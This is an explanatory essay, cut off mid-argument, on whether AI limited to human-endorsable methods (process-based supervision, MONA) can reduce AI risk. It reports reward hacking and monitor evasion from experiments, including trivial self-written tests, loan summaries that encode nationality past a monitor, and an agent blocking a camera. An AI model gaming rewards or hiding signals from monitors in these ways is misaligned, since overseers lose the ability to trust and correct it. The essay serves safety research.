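# Can AI limited to methods humans can endorse do enough to reduce AI risk?

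## What does it mean to limit an AI to methods people can endorse?

Developers train many of today's artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system acts, a scoring rule gives its actions a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Nobody has to know beforehand how to do the task well, so reinforcement learning can produce abilities that the designers lack. It can also produce reward hacking, where the system scores well in a way the designers did not intend. People can often spot and patch a simple reward hack, but they may not notice a long one inside a plan that no human can follow.

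Several researchers have proposed to deal with this by narrowing what a system can learn. Overseers would reward a step only for how sensible it looks to them before they see how it turns out. An *endorsable method* is a step or plan that competent people, given time and an explanation, judge sensible before seeing the result. The drawback is that the system never learns good strategies that people cannot recognise as good even after an explanation. The ability to use such strategies is *unendorsable competence*. The *endorsement limit* is the highest capability a system can reach when overseers reward only endorsable methods.

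How much the limit's drawbacks matter depends on the work AI is needed for. One hope in AI safety is that AI will do much of the work of making advanced AI safe: alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and on telling whether they do), defence against attacks, and verification. That work would have to get the world through the *transition*, the period from today's AI to a world in which vastly superhuman AI is either safe or reliably prevented. The limit is well worth accepting if AI can do this work using only methods people can endorse. Otherwise, the limited system would be safe but would leave the main problem unsolved.

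### A cheaper car sensor

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (Byrnes, 2023) uses the example of a project to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor some cars use to measure distances. Under *outcome-based supervision*, developers would let an AI run the project and reward it at the end, based on the finished sensor's cost and performance. The reward would strengthen whatever contributed to the result, such as a clever optical design. It would also strengthen sending a supplier a misleading email to get a lower price, or tweaking the test bench to make a poor sensor look good, as long as nobody caught it.

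*Process-based supervision* rewards each step for how good it looks to an overseer, not for its results. In Byrnes's example, the AI thinks for a while and then prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches to automobile lidar with their bills of material. It thinks again and prints a smaller step within that one, which is to search every paper and patent on the subject and group them by approach. It continues breaking the work into smaller steps in this way. Every so often, the overseers pick a printout at random, study it carefully, compare it with other things the AI might have printed, and score it. These scores are the only training signal, so whether the lidar ever gets cheaper has no effect on training.

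People already trust many things on this basis. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its deployment plan and modules, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed. They add that judging steps is useful when outcomes come too late or are too expensive to collect, such as in forecasts over several decades, AI policy and alignment research. Alignment research is the most important of these here. If the decisive result of a piece of alignment research is whether some later, far more capable system turns out to be safe, nobody can generate thousands of such results to train on.

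Most real systems would probably fall between purely outcome-based and purely process-based. For an AI that advises on business decisions, Stuhlmüller and Byun describe an outcome-based version that learns from the returns its decisions earned, and a process-based version that imitates decisions that a supervisor, using AI tools to check them, judged good before seeing the results. A mixed version would also imitate such decisions, but would use predicted long-term figures to choose between options that look about equally good.

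### Why later reward does not reach earlier steps

The most exact statement of the idea comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The difference from ordinary reinforcement learning is easiest to see in symbols. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy $\pi$, a rule that picks an action in each situation, such that at every step $i$

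$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^{2}\,r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}\,r_{T}\big]\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation, or state, at step $i$; $\pi(s_i)$ is the action the policy picks in that state from all the available actions $a$; $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in that state; $r_{i+1}$, $r_{i+2}$ and so on are the rewards at later steps; and $T$ is the last step of the task. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over the ways the rest of the task might go. $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. Argmax selects the action that makes the whole outer bracket as large as possible. The sum in the square brackets produces long-range planning, because the policy can pick an action with no immediate reward if it leads to large rewards later.

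MONA drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\Big(r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)\Big)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the action, and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Both apply only to step $i$, so the optimisation is short-sighted ("myopic"), and any foresight the system gains through its reward comes from the overseer.

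Farquhar and colleagues try this on a programming task with two steps. At step 1, a language model reads a problem in plain English and writes ten tests for a program that would solve it. At step 2, it writes the program, and most of its reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes. The main reward at step 1 depends on whether the tests are valid and correct, not on whether they cover the problem, and it counts a tenth as much as the reward at step 2. Suppose the model could write either demanding tests, 60 per cent of which its program would pass, or trivial ones, all of which it would pass. (These figures are invented, and $\gamma$ is set to 1.) Both sets are correct, so they earn the same reward at step 1.

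| Choice at step 1 | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total that trains step 1 in ordinary reinforcement learning | Total that trains step 1 in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the model towards trivial tests. MONA favours neither trivial nor thorough tests, because the reward at step 2 trains the model to write programs that pass but doesn't affect its earlier choice of tests. If the overseer adds even a little approval for thorough tests, say 0.05, MONA favours them. In the actual experiment, the overseer did not consider coverage, and the MONA model still did better on held-out tests than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

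A short proof in the paper shows that, in general, an ordinary agent choosing an action could gain from controlling any later state or reward, while a MONA agent could gain only from controlling the state and rewards of the current step. One of those rewards is the overseer's approval, so the agent still has an incentive to make a step look better than it is. In the programming task, for example, the model can write a program that merely lists the expected answer to each test. MONA doesn't protect against this trick because it fits inside one step, so overseers have to choose steps small enough to judge.

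Overseers must also set $r^A$ without using anything that happened after the action. Before they score a step, they may ask the AI to explain it, run a prediction market (where traders bet on forecasts), or spend thousands of hours on research, but they may not wait for the result and work backwards. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, distinguish two sources of foresight. Humans can inspect the foresight that comes through the reward, because a human put it there. The other kind comes through optimisation, and the sum in the first formula supplies it. Developers can also combine the two by letting the optimisation look a fixed number of steps ahead. A longer horizon usually gives a more powerful system and more room for reward hacks that stretch over several steps.

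### What different authors mean by "process"

The idea is much older than the acronym MONA. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which would take direction from an overseer's approval instead of from outcomes. Stuhlmüller and Byun set out the contrast between process and outcome in 2022, and credited any new ideas in their account mainly to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Holden Karnofsky, who also got the idea mainly from Christiano, discussed it in an essay on how developers might align transformative AI if it arrived very soon. Byrnes later learned, after many hours and a 7,000-word comment thread, that he had misunderstood Karnofsky. When MONA appeared in January 2025, Byrnes asked in the comments on the blog post whether it was the same idea. One of the paper's authors replied that it was, and that it had probably come from Christiano too.

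Stuhlmüller and Byun describe a process-based system as one made of pieces that each have a role people understand, with as little opaque computation as possible inside any piece. Karnofsky's version, as Byrnes reconstructs it, doesn't limit opaque computation. An AI could brainstorm for five hours in a way nobody can read and then propose to send a certain email. This still counts as process-based if the proposal makes sense to the overseers, the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours, and the overseers' score for the email is used to adjust only what the AI did since its previous proposal.

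Machine-learning researchers also use "process supervision" to mean scoring each step of a solution, as in work on mathematical problems by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023). Farquhar and colleagues point out that such scores don't necessarily prevent reward hacking if a standard algorithm then propagates them through the whole sequence. The system learns a process that looks good at each step and also earns a high reward at the end, and a disguised hack can do both. In their experiments, both kinds of agent received the same step-by-step scores. A developer can therefore score each step without stopping reward from flowing back to earlier steps, or do the reverse.

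These differences change what the endorsement limit applies to. If every piece of thinking has to be small and intelligible, the limit applies to the thinking itself. If people only have to endorse the proposals, an AI may think in ways no human could, but it still has to get people to see why its proposals make sense. Byrnes doubts that an AI could do anything significant even under this looser arrangement.

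### Thought of, recognised, or merely checked

It is easy to run together three quite different demands that people might make of an AI's work.

The strictest interpretation is that the AI may use only methods that people would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues describe a form of approval that comes close to this, in which the overseer asks whether a step would help the overseer personally finish the task. It is among the safest and most restrictive options they list, because it rules out any plan the overseer couldn't have carried out.

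A looser standard requires only that people recognise the method once someone explains it. Under this standard, which matches the definition of an endorsable method above, the overseer predicts how useful a step will be if the AI carries on from there. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing and executing it, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this form of approval to be the right one in many cases. It also allows superhuman work. An AI may operate at a speed and scale that no person can match or, as Farquhar and colleagues note in the blog post, come up with a new strategy and explain to people why it would work. In the lidar project, a laser arrangement that no engineer on the team had considered would be endorsable if the AI proposed it with an argument that all of them could follow.

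The loosest standard requires only a *checkable result*, an output whose correctness people can test even if nobody understands how the AI found it. One example is a sensor that measures distances accurately on a test bench that hasn't been tampered with. A clearer example is a formal proof that a computer can verify. But rewarding an AI for passing a check means rewarding an outcome, which again gives the AI an incentive to fool the check. The MONA paper's list of approval methods shows how the safety benefit shrinks as approval depends more on observed outcomes. Most of it is gone once overseers let the AI carry out its plan in a simulator and score what they see, and doing the same in the real world is ordinary reinforcement learning.

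Some arrangements fall between these demands. Overseers might have a prediction market or a commissioned research team do the forecasting. The AI's plans would then have to be justified by these stronger forecasts, though they might not make sense to any single person. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders in such a market could correctly predict that a plan will earn a high reward without mentioning that it does so by cheating.

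Whether people can endorse a method also depends on when they judge it. In the second game of its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players took for a blunder. They understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer who scored the move when AlphaGo played it would have marked it down, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. The episode doesn't show whether a good explanation would have changed the experts' minds at the time, because AlphaGo had none to offer.

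### Does the work need superhuman AI?

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that safety plans based on readable reasoning have three goals, of which a developer can achieve only two at once: superhuman capability, a transcript that faithfully records the reasoning behind an answer, and a transcript that people can read. On this argument, a superhuman system will produce either a faithful transcript that people can't fully follow or a readable one that is simplified or misleading. A transcript can be both faithful and readable, but then the reasoning is as fallible as ours.

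The commenter's example was the chess endgame table, a database that gives the right move for every position with only a few pieces left. No short explanation covers all those moves. "Get the rook into play" is a loose summary, but the only complete explanation is the calculation itself. The commenter added that as AlphaGo improved, it chose the same moves as human experts increasingly often, until it passed a certain strength and the overlap began to shrink.

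Another commenter accepted the trade-off but said it wasn't urgent. People will eventually want superhuman capability, the commenter argued, but a huge amount of safety research doesn't require it. Developers could give it up for now, keep the reasoning faithful and readable, and have a safe system at about human level. This is the basic case for endorsable AI, and it depends on whether "a huge amount" is enough and whether developers who could go further would keep holding back. The commenter called a world where they kept holding back scary, though not impossible.

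The argument about transcripts has less force against MONA and Karnofsky's version than it first seems, because neither needs a faithful record of what the AI was thinking. Both need a proposal that holds up when competent people examine it, and the argument for a proposal can be sound even if the AI reached it another way. Overseers still couldn't endorse many moves from an endgame table, because there is no argument to examine. But they could endorse an experiment that an AI found through an unreadable search, if the AI then defended it in two pages that an expert can follow. The danger is that those two pages could be persuasive but wrong.

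### A system nobody has built yet

No frontier system, meaning one of the most capable of its time, appears to have been limited to learning endorsable methods yet. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and their developers could probably detect and patch reward hacks before anything catastrophic happened. Commercial pressure also discourages developers from building such a system. Stuhlmüller and Byun observed in 2022 that a developer can almost always improve a system on any one measure by training the whole system on that measure.

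The leading systems of 2026 seem to learn largely from outcomes, although the evidence for this is indirect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses an accident at OpenAI in which a grader scored the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The affected grader was used in 1.5 per cent of the training attempts of the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. If grading the reasoning was an accident, then OpenAI intended the reward to depend on what the reasoning produced. Redwood worries that even a little of this grading could make a model's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring, which fits the MONA paper's warning about step-level scores inside ordinary reinforcement learning.

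When a 2026 AI system produces alignment research or finds a software flaw, the achievement shows what endorsable AI could do only if competent people, given the method and an explanation of it but not the result, would have called the method sensible.

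## How capable can such a system become?

The endorsement limit depends mostly on how well people can judge proposals, because the system gets its long-range guidance from their judgement. David Lindner, a co-author of the MONA paper, expects MONA to allow research well beyond human ability, while Byrnes doubts that a system trained this way could do anything significant. The experiments so far are too small to show which of them is right.

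### Judging is often easier than inventing

Lindner made the optimistic case in a podcast interview with Filan. When he advises students, he often reads research proposals that he would never have come up with but thinks somebody should definitely carry out. He reasoned that an AI trained on his feedback could therefore become a much better researcher than he is. Developers could go further by using better researchers as judges.

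Lindner said it was very hard to be precise about this, but he guessed that MONA could produce "significantly" superhuman systems, good enough to do things like automate alignment research. He didn't claim they would match the best system that outcome-based training could produce with luck or a well-specified reward.

He imagines starting with a pre-trained language model and giving it something like a research task. Overseers would let the AI work for an hour and grade its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. He would choose the longest step in which the AI couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from, because a longer step leaves more room to find a good strategy.

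Farquhar and colleagues prove a modest version of the optimistic claim. Suppose an expert follows a policy $\pi$, and the approval for each action is an accurate forecast of the reward the expert would go on to earn after it. Let $Q_\pi(s,a)$ be the total expected reward if the AI takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert then takes over. If training works perfectly, MONA gives the policy

$$\pi_{\text{MONA}}(s)=\operatorname{argmax}_{a}\,Q_\pi(s,a)$$

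The expert's usual action is one of the options, so the chosen action is at least as good by this measure. A standard theorem then shows that choosing this way at every step earns at least as much overall as the expert would:

$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ \ge\ V_\pi(s)$$

Here $V$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards. A chess player could improve in the same way. If she always played the move she rated highest, she would do at least as well as she does with her usual play. This assumes she could accurately rate every legal move by how well she would do if she made it and then played the rest of the game in her usual way.

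The paper also shows that if the forecasts describe the best possible policy instead of the expert's, MONA finds that policy. So the quality of the forecasts limits what a system can do, and looking only one step ahead does not.

Neither proof shows how far a system would surpass its judge. Filan suggested measuring this with Go. Researchers could train a program like AlphaGo using the approval of a Go program that plays about as well as a good amateur, then see how much stronger than its judge it became. Lindner called this a great proposal and pointed out that open-source versions of AlphaGo now exist.

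### How much a better judge is worth

A simple model shows how much the judge's accuracy matters. Suppose an AI writes $n$ proposals at random, and their true quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A judge scores each proposal, and the scores are also normally distributed. The correlation between score and true quality is $r$, which is 0 if the scores are worthless and 1 if they are perfect.

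In this model, a proposal with score $s$ has an average quality of $r s$. If $m_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality of the best-scored proposal}]=r\,m_n$$

| Number of proposals | Expected top score $m_n$ | Quality of the winner if $r=0.5$ | Quality of the winner if $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
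| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

Even the weaker judge does quite well. Only about one random proposal in 19 would be as good as the one this judge picks, on average, from a thousand, and only about one in 130 would be as good as the judge's average pick from a million. But the stronger judge does better with a thousand proposals than the weaker judge does with a million, because $m_n$ grows very slowly. Improving people's judgement, for example with better explanations, can therefore help more than a thousandfold increase in proposals.

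A quality of 2.43 means 2.43 standard deviations above the AI's own average, so if nearly all of the AI's proposals are useless, the winner may be useless too. Training can raise the average of the next batch by making high-scoring kinds of proposal more common. Repeating this process could eventually produce proposals far better than any in the original million.

### When proposals exploit the judge's errors

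Unfortunately, training also breaks the assumption that made the table work. Split the score into true quality $q$ and the judge's error $e$, which has standard deviation 1 and is unrelated to quality among random proposals:

$$s=r\,q+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

The weaker judge's score is about $s=0.5q+0.87e$. The best-scored of a thousand random proposals has an average quality of 1.62 and an average error of 2.81, so about three quarters of its score comes from the judge's error. The proposal is still good on average, because nothing searched for ways to increase the error separately from the quality.

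Training searches for proposals that the judge overrates, since it strengthens whatever raises the score. As an invented example, suppose the AI learns a style of proposal with an error of 10 and a quality of −2. Its score is about 7.7, far above the 4.86 expected from the best of a million random proposals, but its quality is worse than that of about 98 per cent of them. The judge's correlation of 0.5 with quality was measured on random proposals, so it no longer applies.

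*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues trained systems to score well according to a model that stood in for the real standard. As the training pressure increased, performance by the real standard rose at first, then fell.

MONA limits this problem to what an AI can do in a single step, but doesn't remove it. A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post asked whether an AI for using computers would learn actions that looked good to its judges but achieved nothing. A co-author replied that an overseer might mistakenly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the task was to book a table, but would then see the history and approve going back, so the AI would be inefficient rather than useless. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate effect of each click. This reply is convincing for restaurant bookings, where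 mistakes show up within seconds, but less so for research, where a project can go in the wrong direction for months before anyone notices.

Better forecasting doesn't always help either. Filan described an AI that sets up a company which will make its profits dishonestly. The danger is that an overseer will foresee the profits but not the dishonesty, and approve. An overseer who didn't foresee the profits would have no special reason to approve, and one who foresaw both would refuse. Lindner thought such partial foresight unlikely in a person who imagines a plan step by step, but agreed that a prediction market could produce it. He said he had no general answer to how developers should construct approval. Developers therefore can't safely raise the limit with more accurate forecasts of success unless those forecasts also reveal how the success would come about.

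### Byrnes's case for a low limit

An *alignment tax* is the capability, time or money that developers give up to make a system safer. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes calls the tax for this kind of system potentially infinite, meaning that the AI might be unable to do anything significant. He thinks the tax might have been zero or even negative for the AI of 2023, but expects it to become very large as AI gets close to transforming the world.

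He asks readers to imagine an employee who, whenever she writes an email, believes the world will end just before she presses Send. Her boss will then read the email and judge whether sending it would have been right for the project. The world doesn't end, but she believes the same about the next email. Even lazy or corrupt employees care a little about what happens after they press Send, if only because they have a meeting with the boss next week. This employee cares only about how the email looks to her boss. If the project makes progress, it is because the boss can tell which emails would help.

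Byrnes thinks a boss who audits an AI's proposals often can't tell which ones will help, because she hasn't been doing the work. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but to see why, the boss would need to know a lot about the design so far, aerospace engineering and metallurgy. She would have to pick the proposal out of a thousand or a million similar-looking ones as the only one that helps, so finding it reasonable isn't enough. Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the boss did it herself, unless each audit involves redoing a large part of the work.

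Byrnes also thinks the AI would be bad at finding things out. In his lidar example, the AI says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for a certain kind of laser pulse, and asks to buy a safety standard for $225. The auditor can check whether she would be unsure about this, but not whether the AI is. The AI may already know the answer and be asking because the request looks diligent. Overseers can reward requests that seem likely to resolve the AI's confusion, but they can't directly reward requests that do resolve it. The AI also wouldn't learn good actions whose reasons people can't follow. Byrnes thinks thorough audits with AI assistance would reduce this loss of capability but not eliminate it.

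There are decent replies to much of this. The AI can give the auditor the missing context. It might explain that a certain range of tempering temperatures would make these bolts brittle, that the supplier's data sheet doesn't give the temperature used, and that the wing design depends on it. An engineer could check most of that without redoing the project. In the comments on the MONA blog post, someone who had worked on the project suggested having AI debaters argue over which of two next steps was better until they convinced a human rater. The rater would penalise a leap she couldn't follow, even a correct one, and prefer several smaller steps to the same conclusion. This would allow some good actions whose reasons humans can't follow at first. It wouldn't help if nobody could break the leap into smaller steps, and the reasoning an AI displays may not be what produced its proposal.

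The objection about information seems weaker. An overseer can ask whether a competent person in the AI's position would want the safety standard. She will sometimes buy a document the AI didn't need or refuse one it needed. These mistakes waste money and time, but they shouldn't stop a project unless they are very common.

Much of the disagreement is about where the AI's competence comes from. If an AI starts with no knowledge of how to run a project, the auditor has to use scores to pick out the useful steps from a huge number of useless ones, and Byrnes's standard of one in a million seems fair. A language model trained on human text already proposes mostly sensible steps, so the auditor only has to steer it toward better ones, which a fairly inaccurate judge can do. However, the further the system gets beyond what it learned from people, the more it depends on the auditor's judgement,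 and the stronger the objection becomes.

Byrnes gives a similar caveat. He assumes that future AI will learn a model of the world, plan with it and use reward to learn which situations are valuable, much as he thinks a human brain learns during its lifetime. He warns that his conclusions might not apply to systems based on language models, and tells readers with different expectations to form their own opinions. Today's leading systems start as language models and then get a lot of reinforcement learning, so this caveat covers them only in part. He also worried that there were good counterarguments to his complaints that he hadn't tried hard enough to find.

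### MONA's three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings, with the same feedback for both methods in each main comparison.

The first setting was the programming task described earlier, in which a language model writes tests and then a program to pass them. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. Their model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was already good at such problems, so they made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions.

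The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the MONA model on the held-out tests but passed more of its own tests, because it had learned to write trivial ones. According to Lindner, it would often test only a special case, such as an empty list for which the right answer is zero, and then write a program that always returned zero.

Filan asked why MONA didn't also lead to trivial tests, since trivial tests were correct and would presumably earn the same reward. Lindner thought the grader, another language model, was probably responsible. It was instructed to score only validity and correctness, but it seemed to score thorough tests slightly higher anyway. The team didn't try a version that rewarded only correctness. Lindner thought the grader was a reasonable stand-in for human overseers, who may have a vague sense that a set of tests is odd without knowing what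 the AI is trying to do. If he is right, MONA can work with quite imprecise judgement, but the experiment doesn't show what happens when a bad step looks just as good as a good one.

The second setting was a loan decision. A model summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers wanted the model to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any hint of nationality in the summary. They constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the right answer 70 per cent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that used only cash flow could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

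Ordinary reinforcement learning produced near-perfect decisions, which should have been impossible without using nationality, and the monitor detected almost nothing. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced the model's performance. In one example, the model described the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The MONA model scored close to the maximum achievable without using nationality, and changing the nationality had no effect.

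In a variation of this experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. The hidden signals came back, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. The model had learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. This result supports the paper's warning about basing approval on simulated outcomes.

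The third setting was a 4×4 grid containing two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the episode. But each box in the hole earned 1 point, so an agent could score more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both into the hole. Approval came from the forecasts of a policy that already did the task perfectly in the intended way.

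With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead pushed in a single box. Agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. The researchers then added random noise to the approval to imitate a worse overseer. The agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without cheating.

### What the experiments leave untested

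These results show that MONA can outperform ordinary training when the reward is flawed and the flaw is easy to exploit. They are much weaker evidence about the endorsement limit. The researchers chose settings in which ordinary training would lead to cheating, so they measured the benefit of avoiding bad strategies that nobody understands. None of the settings contained a good strategy that nobody understands, so the experiments could not measure how much performance MONA loses by missing one.

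The improvement in programming is also hard to interpret, because the model could already write good programs. It may have learned mainly to ignore the instruction to write bad ones, rather than learning something its overseer didn't know.

One commenter on the blog post asked how MONA would compare with letting the overseer AI choose each action. A co-author replied that true performance rose during training on both language-model tasks, so if the overseer and the untrained agent were the same model, MONA had produced an agent better than its overseer. He conceded that this argument doesn't quite work for programming, because only the agent had been told to perform badly. Some of the reward also came from running the programs and checking the loan decisions, not from an AI's opinion. The results are therefore encouraging but weak evidence that a system can surpass its overseer.

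Another commenter wanted to see MONA tested on tasks not chosen for being easy to cheat on. The author said the team had tried more realistic tasks, but found it very hard to get reinforcement learning to work on language models over several steps, with or without MONA. The core team had since moved on to other work. When Filan asked Lindner what follow-up he most wanted, Lindner also named more realistic settings, which he thought would be much easier to build with newer models.

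Heath, an independent researcher, published a follow-up in 2026, but it used the grid with the camera. In the original team's released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time. MONA with perfect approval never led to cheating and gave the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, the other predicted whether it would lead to cheating, and the difference between their predictions was the reward.

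The best agent trained this way never cheated, but did what it was supposed to only 11.9 per cent of the time. This result doesn't establish how much capability is lost under realistic oversight, because the agent had only 1,536 steps of training, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The follow-up shows that an overseer who has to learn what good behaviour looks like may give too little guidance, but not how much the agent would gain from longer training or a better overseer.

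### Would experts have approved Move 37?

Go offers a more demanding test than these experiments. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks Move 37 is a poor example of what a system would lose under the limit, though it is the standard one. In the video of the match, Lee Sedol returned to the table after AlphaGo had played the move and thought about it for a long time. He didn't behave as if his opponent had blundered. The commentators called the move unusual, but to Filan they seemed to understand it fairly well once they saw it.

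Filan guesses that a strong amateur would not have rated Move 37 highly in March 2016, but that a top professional might have. If he is right, experts were more open to the move than the MONA paper suggests. Lindner adds that a team of experts could have debated the move before approving it.

But under MONA, the experts would have had to prefer Move 37 to the ordinary alternatives, not just accept it, because the AI learns whichever action scores highest. Filan himself says they didn't see why it was the best move and remained somewhat sceptical. They would probably have scored a conventional move at least as high, so AlphaGo wouldn't have learned to play Move 37.

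Filan thinks some of the Go openings that AI introduced are better examples. The first move looks bad because the opponent seems to have a strong answer. Then the AI plays a reply that the human hadn't considered, and this happens twice more before the human realises that the first move was good. An expert who would reject the first move on its own would often approve of it after playing through the next ten moves, in a game that usually lasts about 200. On this account, much of what seems beyond human understanding in Go is only a few steps beyond what people can see unaided.

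A system that misses some brilliant moves could still be superhuman if it consistently chose moves that experts can recognise as good. Lindner expects MONA to miss some exceptional moves but still become much stronger than the best human players, or at least advance people's understanding of the game. Nobody can say how strong it would become without running something like the experiment Filan proposed.

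### Does the limit rise as people learn?

The same Go expert's approval would be worth more today than in 2015. Filan notes that AI showed players that several of their beliefs about openings were wrong. Professionals can come to immediately recognise a move they once rejected, and the endorsement limit rises when they do.

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2023) used a superhuman Go program to assess more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played new moves more often, and those moves were more likely to be good than new moves had been before. A player can memorise a program's moves without understanding them, so better play doesn't prove better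 judgement, but it would be surprising if judgement hadn't improved at all.

Chess provides a more direct test of whether experts can learn new concepts from a machine. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev, McGrath and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected concepts that seemed new to human chess and that another AI could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new positions. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice, but the result suggests that some of what AlphaZero had learned was new to people and still possible for them to learn.

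AlphaGo and AlphaZero learned from winning and losing, so they could discover good moves that no person would have approved. A system limited to methods humans can endorse would find it harder to make such discoveries. People might still learn from the proposals it explains, or from a separate system that developers trained on outcomes and used only in games or simulations. Each improvement in human judgement would then raise the level of performance the limited system could reach.

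Under MONA, overseers can't score an action using its own results, but they could also learn general lessons from how earlier projects turned out, and would presumably apply them to later ones. This could raise the limit on capability, but it could also slowly bring back the reward hacking that MONA is supposed to prevent. If a project only appeared to succeed, its overseers would learn to approve the methods that had fooled them. Go and chess players face much less of this risk because they can test a new idea by playing it and seeing whether they win.

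## What would AI have to accomplish for the transition to be safe?

Whether AI limited to methods humans can endorse could do enough depends on what it would have to accomplish, and researchers disagree widely about that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that only an AI powerful enough to stop every other dangerous AI project could make the world safe. Paul Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that many smaller contributions could greatly reduce the danger. They disagree about AI, but they are also partly answering different questions, since Yudkowsky is describing what would make the world safe and Christiano is describing what would reduce the danger.

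### Three meanings of "suffice"

The most demanding goal for AI would be to bring about an "endgame," a term used by a commenter on the third essay in Joe Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* In an endgame, the risk that AI destroys humanity's future is negligible, either forever or for long enough that people can carefully plan what to do next.

A more modest aim is to keep the risk low at each stage. Today's AI would have to help control the next generation only until people had good reason to trust that generation, which would then help control the one after. The risk at each stage has to be quite small, because the risks accumulate. If the transition had ten stages with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe at each, the chance of getting through all ten would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. At 1 per cent per stage, it would be about 90 per cent.

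The least demanding standard is that AI lowers the risk at all. AI that cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 per cent to 35 per cent would be well worth having, although the transition still wouldn't be safe. So even if AI limited to methods humans can endorse can't end the danger for good, it could still be useful.

Yudkowsky asks what it would take to end the danger. His standard of safety is surprisingly low, since he would accept an AI that did the necessary task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But he insists that the AI be powerful enough to do the task.

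Others think of the transition in stages. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", so that companies in several countries could work safely towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rohin Shah, who heads Google DeepMind's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety team, takes a similar view of research. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he described alignment work as looking at what goes wrong now, forecasting what might go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and addressing it with fairly normal machine-learning research.

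Carlsmith mainly asks how to improve the odds of a safe transition, which he explicitly distinguishes from trying to guarantee safety no matter how hard the problem turns out to be.

### Why Yudkowsky thinks weak AI can't end the danger

*AGI Ruin* is a long numbered list, and the argument that matters most for endorsable AI is spread over several items. It has four premises:

1. A weak AI may be safe, but it doesn't stop anyone else from building a stronger one that destroys the world.
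2. Stopping them requires a *pivotal act*, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building such an AI.
3. No pivotal act is weak. An AI that could perform one could also kill everyone if its developers had failed to align it.
4. No pivotal act relies on an output that people could check first and then safely use.

If people can't check any plan for a pivotal act in advance, AI limited to methods they can endorse presumably can't perform one. In that case, if only a pivotal act can end the danger, this kind of AI can't end it.

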